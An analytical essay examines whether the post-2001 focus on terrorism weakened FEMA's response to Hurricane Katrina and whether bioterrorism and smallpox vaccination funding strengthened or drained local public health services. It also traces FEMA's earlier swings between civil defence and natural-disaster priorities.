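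In New Orleans, funding a shared capability did not produce a working one. Roberts recounts in the Hoover Institution essay that the city and seven nearby parishes won a $7 million federal grant in 2003 to link their emergency radios and telephones. DHS liked to cite dual-use projects of this kind, but the mayor's office could not choose between competing proposals, and no one ever installed the system. It might not have helped much anyway. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, told the House inquiry that the main communications problem in Katrina was "basic operability", because wind, flooding and power cuts had disabled the equipment. The Heritage Foundation adds that the flood submerged the city's fire stations and much of the gear bought with federal grants.

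### Four readings of the failure

Katrina was a natural disaster but not a frequent hazard. It led to three major disaster declarations, three statewide field operations and full use of the federal government's national coordination centres. An agency with ample money for ordinary floods might still have failed, so a shortage of flood money cannot by itself explain what happened in New Orleans.

In the weeks after the storm, Perrow compared the response to Katrina with the response to four hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004, when FEMA seemed to have done reasonably well. He offered four readings:

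- FEMA had been getting steadily worse for years, but few people noticed in 2004 because the storms did less damage and attracted fewer stories about failure.
- FEMA had got worse, but it made a special effort in Florida because the state mattered to the administration politically.
- FEMA had not got worse. Katrina, and Hurricane Rita a few weeks later, would have overwhelmed even a well-run agency.
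- FEMA had got substantially worse, though undoing a good agency takes time, and it took a disaster on Katrina's scale to expose the damage.

Perrow preferred the last of these, mainly because of the kind of mistakes FEMA made. It held up evacuation flights while it looked for air marshals and security screeners. It turned away volunteer doctors who were not licensed in the state, and it refused requests for help that did not arrive on the proper form, even though the fax machines were down. Having too much to do would explain a shortage of people and supplies, but not the insistence on paperwork. Perrow suspected that experienced managers had left, morale had fallen, and the remaining staff were afraid to act without permission.

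The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. Perrow relied heavily on early press reports, and some early reports from New Orleans were unreliable. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, rumours and media accounts of lawlessness delayed federal workers, and many of about 1,000 FEMA employees heading to the city turned back on August 31. Perrow also said he knew of no research linking low morale to rule-following, and called for much more research on the responses to the Florida hurricanes, Katrina and Rita.

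FEMA had been part of DHS for more than a year by the 2004 hurricane season, and the Heritage Foundation points out that there was little criticism of its speed in either 2003 or 2004. Joining DHS had evidently not stopped FEMA from handling large hurricanes. But its response to the 2004 Florida hurricanes doesn't show whether the agency had been weakened, because a weakened FEMA could still have coped with them.

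Dave Liebersbach, the president of the National Emergency Management Association, argued before Katrina that the successful response to the 2004 storms was a legacy of earlier programmes. In April 2005 he told a House subcommittee that if the same storms came five years later, "we will fail the way we are going". He expected the decline to take years, but Katrina came four months later. The failure therefore came much sooner than his account would predict, unless the size of the storm explains the difference.

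As for political favour, Perrow mentions that FEMA approved more than $31 million for Florida residents whom the hurricanes had not affected. This could reflect generosity to an important state or just careless payments, and it has little bearing on how fast FEMA moved people and supplies.

### Staff and emergency teams

The best evidence of decline concerns FEMA's staff. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that when Katrina struck, about 500 of the agency's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant and eight of its ten regions had acting directors. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003.

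Bill Carwile, who led the federal response in Mississippi, said he never had enough people. He could send supervisors to the coastal counties but lacked similar staff for the wrecked cities of Gulfport, Biloxi and Pascagoula. FEMA eventually filled posts in the state with Forest Service employees and firefighters from cities around the country.

FEMA's national emergency response teams had also declined. These teams go to the scene of a disaster, set up a joint command with state officials and direct the federal effort. Carwile described an earlier team of about 125 people, chosen from around the country, that practised regularly and had its own satellite equipment. After 2002, he said, the team lost its funding and equipment and stopped holding exercises. On June 30, 2004, the senior officials who lead federal operations at disaster sites warned Brown in a memo that the teams were not ready.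 The House inquiry found no sign that anyone acted on the warning.

This was an absolute loss, and it bore directly on the Katrina response. The grant totals do not show it because they count money for states and cities, not FEMA's own capacity. But it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the focus on terrorism. The timing of the team cuts fits FEMA's absorption into DHS, although the inquiry does not trace where the money went. Many FEMA veterans were reaching retirement age, as in other agencies. Job satisfaction was also low, and resentment of the new department may have contributed. Perrow cites a union survey in which 80 percent of respondents thought FEMA had become a poorer agency, but it covered only 84 people.

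Filling every vacancy would not have ended the shortage. Scott Wells, the deputy head of the federal operation in Louisiana, testified that a regional office of 90 people could run a coordination centre or send teams into the field, but not both.

In its chapter on FEMA, the inquiry found that the response was in some respects larger than any before it, and that the same system would have succeeded in a lesser disaster. It also found that poor staffing, training and organisation made FEMA's failure "all but inevitable". Both findings can be true if FEMA had enough trained people for one large disaster but not for three states at once. On that view, the failure required both FEMA's decline and a storm of that size, which is close to Perrow's preferred reading.

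### The unfinished hurricane exercise

The Hurricane Pam exercise of July 2004 is the clearest example of preparation that stopped too soon. Its scenario closely resembled Katrina, including the prediction that 100,000 people would fail to leave. According to Roberts's Hoover Institution essay, FEMA's funding ended after $850,000, before officials had worked out how to organise transport and medical care after the storm or what to do if communications failed. The resulting plan was 121 pages long and left many issues "to be determined". In a later briefing, Madhu Beriwal, president of Innovative Emergency Management, told the House inquiry's staff that money for FEMA employees to attend follow-up workshops had been cut.

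Roberts thinks finishing the exercise might have forced Louisiana and New Orleans to make backup plans. This is plausible because the missing parts were among those that failed. But more meetings would not necessarily have helped. Walter Maestri, the emergency manager for Jefferson Parish, recalled that federal officials had confidently explained what each agency would do and that local officials had believed them. Another round of assurances could have made everyone more complacent. Plans also depend on people following them. Most of the roughly 900 people who died in New Orleans were elderly. In one nursing home, where 34 patients died, the staff had ignored the evacuation plans because they did not expect such a severe storm.

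There is also no evidence that the money for Pam went to preparing for terrorism instead. A shortage of planning money at FEMA hampered the exercise, and the department's priorities may have contributed to that shortage.

### The case for keeping FEMA in DHS

Those who wanted FEMA to stay in DHS argued that it had never been able to handle a disaster like Katrina. The Heritage Foundation notes that FEMA had about 2,500 permanent employees and 5,000 reservists, no power to give orders to other federal agencies, and few rescue assets of its own. Local and state governments usually manage alone for the first days, but in a catastrophe they are exhausted from the start, and national resources have to arrive within hours. On this account, FEMA could not deliver those resources that quickly before or after 2003, but a large department could at least reinforce it.

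Hurricane Andrew only partly supports this argument. FEMA was independent in 1992 and still failed, so independence was not enough to protect it, but this does not show that a security mission was harmless. Perrow uses Andrew to support the opposite view, arguing that preparations for nuclear war had absorbed FEMA's money and best equipment during the 1980s, and that preparedness for natural disasters suffered then for much the same reason as it did after 2001.

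The defenders have a stronger case when they point to failures of leadership and of state and local government. Weitz observes that Louisiana responded less effectively than Alabama and Mississippi, although all three dealt with the same FEMA. The comparison is not quite fair, because only Louisiana had a major city under water. More flood money would not have sped up Chertoff's decision to put the national response plan into effect. Weitz notes that the plan allowed DHS to send help before states asked for it, but that Chertoff did not activate it until August 30, more than a day after the hurricane reached the coast.

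Reorganisation could have contributed to the delay in another way. The plan was less than a year old, the procedures for catastrophes were still incomplete, and DHS had taken over writing the plan from the agency that would have to carry it out. A July 2002 Brookings Institution study, quoted by Weitz, had recommended that FEMA stay independent for the time being. It predicted that a merger would probably make FEMA less effective in natural disasters by diverting time and attention to other tasks.

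Roberts calls the Katrina disaster "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Parts of the levees were badly built, and local officials ordered the evacuation too late and without proper provision for the poorest residents. A stronger FEMA would not have changed any of this by the time the storm arrived, but it might have shortened the days-long wait for water, medicine and buses.

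The terrorism priority probably contributed to that wait, more by disrupting FEMA and occupying its attention than by taking grant money away from floods, but how much it contributed is uncertain. Carwile thought he was lucky in Mississippi because many of the people with him had served on one of the old national teams. Asked whether ready teams would have changed the outcome elsewhere, he said only that he couldn't help believing they would have made "some difference in a positive way".

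## Did bioterrorism money strengthen ordinary public health or drain it?

FEMA changed departments, lost grants and lost staff in the same few years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the terrorism priority. Local health departments are a clearer case because nobody reorganised them. They deal with hazards such as tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning every week, and after 2001 the same departments, often the same nurses, also had to prepare for biological attack.

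In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and congressional officials. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003) describes outbreaks centred on six places, the first anthrax infections in the United States from a deliberate release. Five people died. Alarm spread far beyond these outbreaks, and the Texas health department treated every reported white powder as possible anthrax. Health departments were poorly equipped for this work. Months before the attacks, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had reported that only 35 percent of test e-mails to local health departments got through.

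On January 10, 2002, President Bush signed a bill that sent $1.1 billion to the states, the territories and three large cities, according to *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004), a history based on interviews with state officials. Most of the money went through the CDC to health departments, and a smaller part paid for hospital planning. *New York Times Examines Impact of Smallpox Vaccination Plan on Public Health* (California Healthline, 2003), a summary of a Times report, gives a lower figure of $940 million, probably the CDC's part.

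### What the money bought

States received a fifth of their allotment at once and the rest after federal officials reviewed their plans. They could spend the money on planning, laboratories, training, communications and tracking disease. Each plan had to provide a round-the-clock system for sharing health information and at least one epidemiologist, a specialist in how disease spreads, for every metropolitan area of more than 500,000 people. States could not use the money to replace existing programmes.

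These terms made dual use much easier than under the emergency-management grants, which were spent mostly on equipment. An epidemiologist hired because of anthrax can also trace syphilis. Texas went from eight laboratories open during office hours to ten that could work day and night. The state hired 32 people for its regional offices, and local departments hired two or three times as many. Dennis Perrotta, the state epidemiologist, said the new teams also worked on other health problems, and that Texas was much better able to respond to West Nile virus and to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. Ohio's health department could sometimes rehire laid-off staff into bioterrorism jobs.

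Perrotta also said that bioterrorism grants and smallpox took up 90 percent of his time. Even in a state where the money was clearly building capacity, the senior epidemiologist had little time for other work.

### Half a million vaccinations in thirty days

Smallpox kills about 30 percent of the people who catch it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus. The Bush administration feared that a hostile government or terrorists might have other stocks. On December 13, 2002, President Bush announced a vaccination programme, though he said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

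The civilian programme was voluntary and had three stages. Health departments would first vaccinate the workers who would investigate an outbreak, treat patients and vaccinate everyone else. They would then offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million other health workers, police officers and firefighters, and finally to members of the public who insisted on it.

State plans called for vaccinating 439,584 people in the first stage of the smallpox program, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), though the federal government usually gave the target as 500,000. The CDC planned to finish in 30 days. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) found that after ten weeks, in early April 2003, health departments had vaccinated 31,297 people, or about 6 percent of the federal target. By the end of July 2004 the total was only 39,579.

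Volunteers had good reasons to hesitate. The vaccine contains a live virus, vaccinia, which can spread from the vaccinated arm to a patient or a child at home. Congress did not pass a plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine until April 2003. By late March, three people had died of heart attacks after vaccination. Researchers later found no more heart attacks than expected by chance, but they did link the vaccine to heart inflammation. Weekly vaccinations fell from 3,000 to 5,000 down to a few hundred by the end of April.

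Health departments had to prepare for the volunteers they expected, so the low turnout saved them little work. Patrick Libbey, the director of the National Association of County and City Health Officials, described the preparations to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on January 29, 2003. In a rehearsal in Arlington County, Virginia, a clinic needed 80 staff to handle 90 to 100 people an hour, or nearly an hour of staff time for each person. Staff had to explain the risks, take a medical history and turn away about 30 percent of those who came, while a well-run flu clinic can get a patient in and out in five minutes. After vaccination, someone was supposed to check each health worker's arm every day.

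The federal government supplied the vaccine and needles free. States and localities paid for nearly everything else from their bioterrorism grants, or from other funds if they had no grant money. The CDC put the cost at $10 to $15 a person, but local officials said this left out planning, training and public education. Later surveys by the associations of local and state health officials found average costs of $204 and $265.

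At those averages, vaccinating all 440,000 people would have cost roughly $90 million to $117 million, or about a tenth of the $940 million. This estimate is rough, since busier clinics would probably have cost less per person. It suggests that the country as a whole had enough money, though individual departments often did not. Local officials quoted by California Healthline said that most of the $940 million was gone by January 2003 and that some local agencies had never received any. In May, when few people were still volunteering, the federal government offered the states another $100 million for smallpox. One local official later testified that by then her agency had already "cut other commitments".

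### Clinics and screenings put off

Health departments had begun cutting back children's dental examinations and tuberculosis screenings by the first days of January, before anyone had received the smallpox vaccine under the civilian programme. CBS News' *Smallpox Planning Vs. Polio Shots?* later reported that Memphis had suspended some childhood immunisations and diabetes screenings. Camden County, New Jersey, cancelled family planning clinics, and Wake County, North Carolina, cancelled visits to clients.

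Scherr reports in *Terror Fears Bring New Health Funding* that Onondaga County, New York, received $458,000 for bioterrorism preparedness and spent $485,635 more than that. The county's health commissioner, Lloyd Novick, said the department had to short-change its tuberculosis and cancer programmes and its home visits to women with high-risk pregnancies.

Seattle was fighting its worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years. Its health director, Alonzo Plough, told CBS News that nurses who might have been tracking down infected people were going to smallpox planning meetings instead. One man who had caught the disease while living on the streets went untreated until he turned up at an emergency room in February. Plough also blamed a shrinking budget. The smallpox programme may have slowed the city's response, but it is unlikely to have caused the outbreak, which had started the year before.

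Other places reported little or no harm. A spokesman for Maryland's health department saw no "discernible impact" on daily work. The health director in Berkeley, California, told Scherr that the city had not cut back on anything, but a volunteer health commissioner there worried that staff were spending less time on poor minority neighbourhoods.

The CDC did not deny that other services would suffer. Ed Thompson, one of its deputy directors, called the delays "the price of preparedness".

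### What health departments reported

Libbey's association surveyed local health agencies online in the week before the Senate hearing, and 718 replied. Of these, 58 percent said smallpox work was hurting their other preparations for bioterrorism, and 35 percent said it was hurting other health programmes. Agencies in 182 jurisdictions had deferred, delayed or cancelled clinics for services such as childhood and flu immunisation. But 37 percent said smallpox or other bioterrorism work was improving their other programmes, which Libbey attributed to new working relationships with hospitals, doctors and emergency crews.

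Two other accounts of the association's findings give different numbers. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts*, a trade article from May 2003, reports that 79 percent of the 539 agencies that answered one question saw harm to their other bioterrorism work. About half of the agencies said bioterrorism planning had taken away from other health programmes, and a third said it had helped them. Scherr reports that 53 percent had difficulty maintaining routine services because of bioterrorism preparedness, while 37 percent saw benefits, but gives neither a date nor the number of respondents.

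All three accounts may describe the same survey. Seventy-nine percent of 539 is about 426 agencies, which is 59 percent of 718, and both Libbey's testimony and Scherr's article report that 37 percent saw benefits. The figures therefore shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation of each other. The gap between 35 percent and 53 percent may come from the wording, since the lower figure concerns only smallpox and the higher one all bioterrorism work.

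The association was asking Congress for money at the time, and only about a quarter of local health agencies replied. The percentages also don't measure how much each agency lost, so one that postponed a single flu clinic would count the same as one that stopped looking for tuberculosis.

Outside researchers found less damage. Staiti, Katz and Hoadley (2003), in *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?*, describe visits by the Center for Studying Health System Change to 12 communities chosen to represent the country. They found that public health had become more visible and credible, its infrastructure was stronger, and agencies were communicating better with each other. They called the negative effects modest, mainly staff diverted to other work and delays in some programmes.

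The dates explain much of the disagreement. The visits began in the fall of 2002, when health departments had new money and no smallpox programme to run. As the visits continued into 2003, the researchers heard growing concern that smallpox was taking resources from immunisation, health promotion and screening. The association surveyed health departments about six weeks after the president's announcement, when the strain was probably close to its worst. The two sources suggest that the general bioterrorism grants did more good than harm to ordinary public health, and that the smallpox programme then offset some of the gain.

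### The state budget crisis

Many of the same services were also losing state money. A recession, which had begun in some states before September 11, left most states with large deficits by 2002. Ohio cut its health department's budget by 21 to 25 percent, and the department lost about 60 of its 300 staff and reduced its clinics for mothers and children. Massachusetts practically eliminated a tobacco control programme that had been a national model. Kentucky's health department lost 40 of its 400 positions, and some prenatal clinics there faced opening three days a week instead of five.

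Smallpox vaccination cannot explain most of this. Massachusetts did not close its tobacco programme to free up nurses for vaccination, and its legislature would have faced a deficit of about $3 billion anyway. In general, the budget crisis better explains programme closures and layoffs, while smallpox vaccination better explains clinics that were not held because staff, though still employed, had no time.

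The budget crisis probably also made the smallpox programme more damaging. North Dakota had a balanced budget, and its budget director, Sheila Peterson, told Markowitz and Rosner that the new emphasis on bioterrorism had not drained resources. One small state is weak evidence, but a department with spare capacity could presumably absorb work that a department that had just laid off staff could not.

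The federal money may have caused some of the state cuts. Wisconsin was expecting about $20 million for bioterrorism while facing a deficit of more than $1 billion. John Chapin, a senior state health official, said that legislators saw a chance to cut the state's own health spending because "the feds were doing it". Chapin later resigned over the smallpox programme and was hardly a neutral witness, but every state with a deficit had the incentive he described. The ban on replacing existing programmes limited how a health department could use its grant, but legislators could still feel less need to fund public health themselves.

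Texas shows how frequent hazards could lose funding even if no money moved between programmes. Its legislature was considering a 12 percent cut. Bioterrorism work was safe because the federal government paid for it, so the cut threatened other work, including the state's hepatitis and cancer registries.

### Smallpox against the other catastrophes

In the January survey, more agencies reported harm to their other bioterrorism work than to ordinary health programmes. This is to be expected, because the smallpox clinics drew first on bioterrorism grants and staff that were also meant to prepare for anthrax, plague, chemical weapons and radiation.

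County health officials in Washington State told CBS News that they had shelved preparations for anthrax and other threats to meet federal expectations for smallpox. Anthrax had killed five Americans little more than a year earlier, while there was no public evidence that any terrorist had smallpox. Lisa Kaplowitz, who ran emergency preparedness for Virginia's health department, thought that plague, anthrax and botulism were more likely weapons than smallpox and that smallpox was overshadowing them.

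The administration could answer that the potential damage mattered as well as the likelihood of an attack. Smallpox spreads from person to person and anthrax generally does not, so a smallpox attack could do far more damage. But vaccination within three days of exposure protects most people, which weakens the case for vaccinating so many workers in advance. Libbey wanted a smaller group of vaccinated workers and a tested plan for vaccinating everyone else if a case appeared. The CDC itself later said that 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough.

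Budget totals would not show this kind of displacement. Anthrax planning and smallpox clinics both count as bioterrorism preparedness, so a department could abandon one for the other without changing what it spent under that heading.

Preparing for smallpox helped with one real outbreak. In May and June 2003, monkeypox, a related disease, spread from imported African rodents to pet prairie dogs and from them to people. Six states reported 71 cases. The Institute of Medicine found, mostly from anecdotal reports, that the smallpox programme had made doctors more alert to unusual rashes and had made vaccine and trained vaccinators available. Thirty people received the vaccine. But local experts tried to identify the disease by themselves, and 13 days passed before the CDC heard about it. In a smallpox attack, a delay that long could have led to many deaths. The 2002 grants were meant to improve,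 among other things, the speed of reporting, which matters in almost any epidemic.

### Money without nurses

The federal government could send a state $20 million in a few months, but the state could not hire people that fast. Georges Benjamin, then Maryland's health director, said that states had the money but might not find enough qualified people. Mary Selecky, the health secretary in Washington State, said, "You don't create epidemiologists overnight." At one point Virginia had filled only about a third of its 138 new positions. If a county with ten nurses gets a grant for two more but cannot find anyone to hire, the ten nurses have to do the extra work.

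The new employees often lacked the skills to staff a vaccination clinic. Libbey said in December 2002 that some departments had used their grants to hire specialists in epidemiology, communications and information technology, who could not easily switch to giving vaccinations. The people with the right skills already worked in immunisation and in maternal and child health. This helps to explain why smallpox work could interrupt childhood immunisation clinics even in a department that had a bioterrorism grant. In California, local departments took staff from immunisation more than from any other programme, according to the state health official Angela Coron.

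Nashville had a similar problem. Robert Eadie, the deputy director of its health department, said that projects to eliminate tuberculosis and control syphilis had to redirect staff because the bioterrorism money had gone to equipment and infrastructure. More equipment could even add to the work, since someone had to learn to use and maintain it.

Bioterrorism preparedness can take staff time from ordinary public health without the loss appearing in a budget. In McLean County, Illinois, Scherr found that health workers were spending about 40 hours a month on terrorism preparedness that they would otherwise have spent on tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases. The county's health director valued that time at $25,000 to $30,000 a year.

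A health department's workforce is fixed in the short run, but over several years a state can train epidemiologists, raise salaries and recruit nurses, as Texas had started to do. The smallpox programme left no time for that. According to GAO, states had less than three weeks to write their plans and less than two months to prepare. A slower programme with a smaller target would have needed fewer nurses at once and might have disrupted ordinary services very little. Libbey's association had asked for such a programme, under the slogan "Slow down and stay small", before vaccination began.

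Lasting growth also depended on money that continued after fear of an attack had faded. Benjamin complained that public health had a history of "yo-yo funding", and other state officials worried that the bioterrorism grants would not last. A department has little reason to create a permanent nursing job if the grant that pays for it may end in two years.

The longer-term evidence is mixed. According to Infection Control Today's *Are Bioterrorism Dollars Making Us Safer?*, a Century Foundation working group credited the federal money with considerable improvements in public health but found that substantial weaknesses remained. The group also warned that nobody had clearly defined preparedness. By March 2007 health departments had received $5 billion, and Claims Journal's *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007) reported that the government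 still could not show how the money had made the country better prepared for a biological attack or a flu pandemic.

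## When did frequent disasters displace catastrophic threats instead?

In the 1990s FEMA gave up much of its national security work to concentrate on floods, storms and earthquakes. For much of the previous four decades, FEMA and its predecessors had treated nuclear war as their first concern. Some officials complained that the agency was now neglecting terrorism, and after 2001 it moved in the opposite direction. In all three periods, officials could say that one organisation served every kind of emergency.

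### Civil defence and dual use

The idea of shared preparation is older than the term "all hazards". In 1948 Russell Hopley, who directed civil defence planning, recommended an organisation that would handle natural disasters in peacetime even if the country never needed it for war. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb the next year, the Korean War began in 1950, and the government created a Federal Civil Defense Administration to prepare for attack. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) reports that federal officials still coordinated aid after 180 major disasters between January 1953 and June 1964, nearly half of them floods. But this work was minor compared with the preparations for nuclear war. Civil defence spending peaked in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, at nearly $600 million in 1977 dollars.

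Nuclear war dominated civil defence less outside Washington. Roberts (2014) found in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that by 1955, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed civil defence programmes to work on natural disasters. In Los Angeles, civil defence command posts led the response to a fire that destroyed more than 600 homes. Local civil defence offices also often led the response to regional disasters, such as Hurricane Betsy in 1965.

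States probably had this freedom because the federal government paid for so little. The 1950 civil defence law barred federal spending on state and local equipment or staff. Federal officials could urge a town to prepare for a nuclear attack, but unlike ODP half a century later, they had no equipment grant to withhold if the town prepared for floods instead.

Many of the programmes were weak, though Roberts presents this arrangement as a model for homeland security. After a windstorm killed 40 people on Columbus Day in 1962, the city council in Portland, Oregon, was so unhappy with its civil defence agency's warnings and communications that it closed the agency. Nuclear war dominated the federal agenda, but preparations for it were also thin and did not make the country much safer. In 1960, 35 states and 66 cities reported to Congress that residents had built only 1,565 home fallout shelters.

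By the 1970s people had lost faith in shelters, and several large natural disasters had drawn Congress's attention. In 1974 Congress made dual use official policy by letting the Pentagon's civil defence agency prepare for natural disasters as well as attack. But until 1993, the law allowed civil defence money to be spent on natural disasters only if this "does not detract from attack-related civil defense preparedness". DHS put a similar condition in its grants after Katrina, with terrorism in place of nuclear attack. Under both rules, the catastrophic threat had to justify the spending, and flood managers could use whatever also suited them.

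### FEMA under Reagan

FEMA's first director, John Macy, tried to build a single system for everything from small local emergencies to war. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, chose a successor with different interests, Louis Giuffrida, who had run a counterterrorism training centre in California when Reagan was governor there. Giuffrida asked FEMA's general counsel whether he could rename the agency the Office of Civil Defense, but Congress had fixed the name in law. FEMA also proposed a seven-year civil defence plan costing $4.2 billion.

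Giuffrida wanted FEMA to lead the response to terrorist attacks, though it had neither the staff nor the influence. His deputy wrote a memo that included plans for martial law in a national crisis. In August 1984, Attorney General William French Smith objected to making FEMA an "emergency czar". Giuffrida resigned the following year after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement. Natural disasters lost priority, but terrorism preparedness gained little because FEMA never became an important counterterrorism agency.

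FEMA's relief staff also lacked access to some of its best equipment. Perrow describes a classified communications network, designed to keep the government running after a nuclear attack, that took up more and more of FEMA's budget. Only the Defense Department and the National Security Council could use it, so FEMA's hurricane team had to buy walkie-talkies during Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

William Cumming, a lawyer at FEMA from its creation until 1999, disagreed with this explanation. He told Roberts that FEMA had allowed the use of its security equipment in disasters since 1984, and that its real problem was having too little money and staff for both jobs. But in July 1992, a month before Andrew, FEMA's general counsel advised that the civil defence law did not authorise a federal response to a natural catastrophe. Even if Cumming was right about the usual practice, a manager who had read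 that advice would have had good reason not to use the equipment in a disaster.

Better phones would have solved only part of the problem. FEMA had sent communications equipment to Dade County before Andrew came ashore, but the hurricane hit the homes and offices of the people who were supposed to assess the damage. State officials kept asking what the county needed, and desperate local officials told them to send everything. GAO listed inadequate damage assessments among the main shortcomings of the response. It also recommended that FEMA draw on the resources and expertise of its security division, the National Preparedness Directorate. Not having the division's staff may have hurt the hurricane response more than not having its satellite phones.

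### What James Lee Witt changed

By 1993 FEMA was in danger of being abolished. GAO's *Disaster Management* (1993) says Hurricane Andrew had raised doubts about whether the agency could respond to catastrophes and whether it had learned anything from Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Representative Pete Stark had introduced a bill to close FEMA, and Witt, its new director, asked him for a year to fix the agency.

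A study that Congress commissioned after Hurricane Andrew found that about 38 percent of FEMA's staff and 27 percent of its budget, not counting disaster relief, went to national security. About 1,900 of its 3,000 full-time employees held security clearances. These shares are large, but most of the budget still went elsewhere. The study came after the Cold War had ended, so national security may have taken more in the 1980s.

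In November 1993 Witt abolished the National Preparedness Directorate and replaced it with a small office that worked with the National Security Council. He reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff and removed the security clearances of roughly 750 employees, nearly 40 percent of those who had them. On the study's figures, about 1,100 people had been working on national security, so Witt reassigned only about a tenth of them. The rest may have stayed in similar jobs or moved into general emergency work with their units. GAO later reported that many of the directorate's people and resources had become available for assessing damage and needs after natural disasters.

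The larger financial change came in 1994, when Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act. FEMA moved $146 million authorised by the act and another $50 million in defence-related funds to natural disaster and all-hazards programmes. The total is almost twice the $100 million or so that the study had counted as national security spending, so some of it was probably already paying for general emergency management. The repeal also ended the armed services committees' oversight of FEMA. The committees had lost interest in civil defence by then, and Witt would probably have met much more resistance ten years earlier.

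Witt also interpreted FEMA's legal powers as allowing it to begin a response before a disaster struck, and in August 1993 the agency sent 12 truckloads of supplies to North Carolina ahead of Hurricane Emily. He created a Mitigation Directorate and, in 1997, started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for their own hazards. Seattle used its grants to strengthen schools, bridges and houses against earthquakes, and towns in eastern North Carolina bought out houses in flood-prone areas. About 250 communities had joined by January 2001, according to the Tucson Weekly.

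FEMA also began helping after smaller disasters, including "snow emergencies" for which earlier administrations had refused aid. In these years it prioritized frequent hazards as well as large natural disasters.

### The neglect of terrorism

One longtime FEMA employee told Roberts that Witt had not so much introduced the all-hazards approach as "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". Roberts largely agrees, and argues in both the 2004 paper and the Hoover Institution essay that the all-hazards programme itself caused the neglect of terrorism. Witt gave priority to preparations useful in many kinds of disaster, such as warning and evacuation. By that standard, protective suits for a nerve gas attack will nearly always rank below a better evacuation plan, however terrible the attack would be.

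According to Roberts, FEMA also declined an offer to train first responders for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and the Defense and Justice Departments ran the training instead. A former civil defence official said he had twice asked Witt to take on such training and Witt had refused. Witt, however, said he had asked the attorney general, Janet Reno, to move the Justice Department's preparedness office to FEMA, and she had refused. Both accounts could be true if Witt changed his mind, and he did later advise his successor, Joe Allbaugh, to bring the office into FEMA.

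In October 1996 Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, asked FEMA what was preventing it from doing more. FEMA's general counsel replied that it generally had no authority to spend money on preparedness before a disaster threatened. FEMA had interpreted its powers generously when it sent trucks ahead of Hurricane Emily, but it was much more cautious about terrorism. Admittedly, a hurricane on a weather map is a more definite threat than an undetected attack.

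Witt liked to point out that FEMA had responded to more than 500 emergencies and major disasters in the 1990s, and that only two of them, the bombings in Oklahoma City and at the World Trade Center, were related to terrorism. The tally is a good argument about workload, but it gives a snowstorm and a bombing equal weight. DHS later had the opposite problem, planning for the consequences of attacks without considering their probability.

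The neglect was mostly confined to FEMA, since other departments took on terrorism training. It may still have had a lasting effect, because ODP, the Justice Department's training office, took over most of FEMA's preparedness grants after 2001. If FEMA had run the training in the 1990s, Congress might have had less reason to build up a separate office.

The Hart-Rudman commission on national security also had doubts about FEMA. Frank Hoffman, who directed its homeland security research, told Roberts that the commission considered FEMA a centrepiece but thought it needed "significant resources and culture shock". In its final report, published in early 2001, the commission warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* quotes the commission's conclusion that the country had "no coherent or integrated governmental structures"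 to deal with the threat.

Despite these doubts, the commission did not want to bypass FEMA. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the commission proposed converting the agency into a National Homeland Security Agency. The commission supported the all-hazards approach but wanted to add capabilities, including many that Witt had eliminated.

FEMA had started to shift its focus back toward terrorism before September 11. In May 2001 Allbaugh set up an Office of National Preparedness, mainly to train first responders for terrorist attacks. Giuffrida had created an office with the same name in 1981, and Witt had closed it when he reorganised the agency.

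### Did the neglect matter on September 11?

FEMA's neglect of terrorism during Witt's eight years almost certainly did not make the attacks of September 11 easier to carry out, because the agency did not gather intelligence, arrest suspects or screen airline passengers. In the 1978 hearings on Carter's plan to create FEMA, an administration witness said that the agency would deal only with the consequences of terrorism. A 1997 addition to the federal response plan kept that division, making the FBI responsible for managing the crisis and FEMA for dealing with the consequences.

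Neglect could more plausibly have weakened the response, but the attacks caused fires and collapsed buildings, which call for many of the same skills as an earthquake. Pleasant Mann, the president of FEMA's employee union, told the Tucson Weekly in 2004 that many people "fell down on the job on Sept. 11, but it wasn't us". Mann had an obvious interest in defending the agency, but Roberts's Hoover Institution essay, which argues that Witt left FEMA ill prepared for terrorism, doesn't describe any failure by FEMA that day either.

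A different kind of attack might have exposed the neglect. The Los Angeles Times' *New Anti-Terror Cabinet Agency Urged* reported that the Hart-Rudman commission had expected terrorists to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. FEMA had declined to train first responders for such attacks. The anthrax letters that autumn used a biological weapon, but the response fell mainly to health departments and laboratories, which FEMA did not run.

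Roberts also notes that Witt was lucky not to face a catastrophic disaster in his eight years as director. FEMA's good record in the 1990s is strong evidence that it could handle ordinary disasters, but it doesn't show how the agency would have coped with a nerve gas attack or Katrina.

### The swing back after Katrina

In 2004, Roberts thought that FEMA's reputation for handling natural disasters had protected it. Other agencies in DHS were changing their missions to fight terrorism, but natural disasters were still FEMA's main priority. This fairly described how FEMA's staff saw their job, but the agency was already losing grants and experienced people, as Roberts acknowledged after Katrina in the Hoover Institution essay.

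When Katrina struck, Chertoff's plan to shrink FEMA further was due to take effect on October 1, according to *Organization and Mission of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Directorate* (Bea, 2005). The storm made shrinking the agency politically much harder. *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (Hogue and Bea, 2006) describes widespread criticism of the federal response, especially FEMA's.

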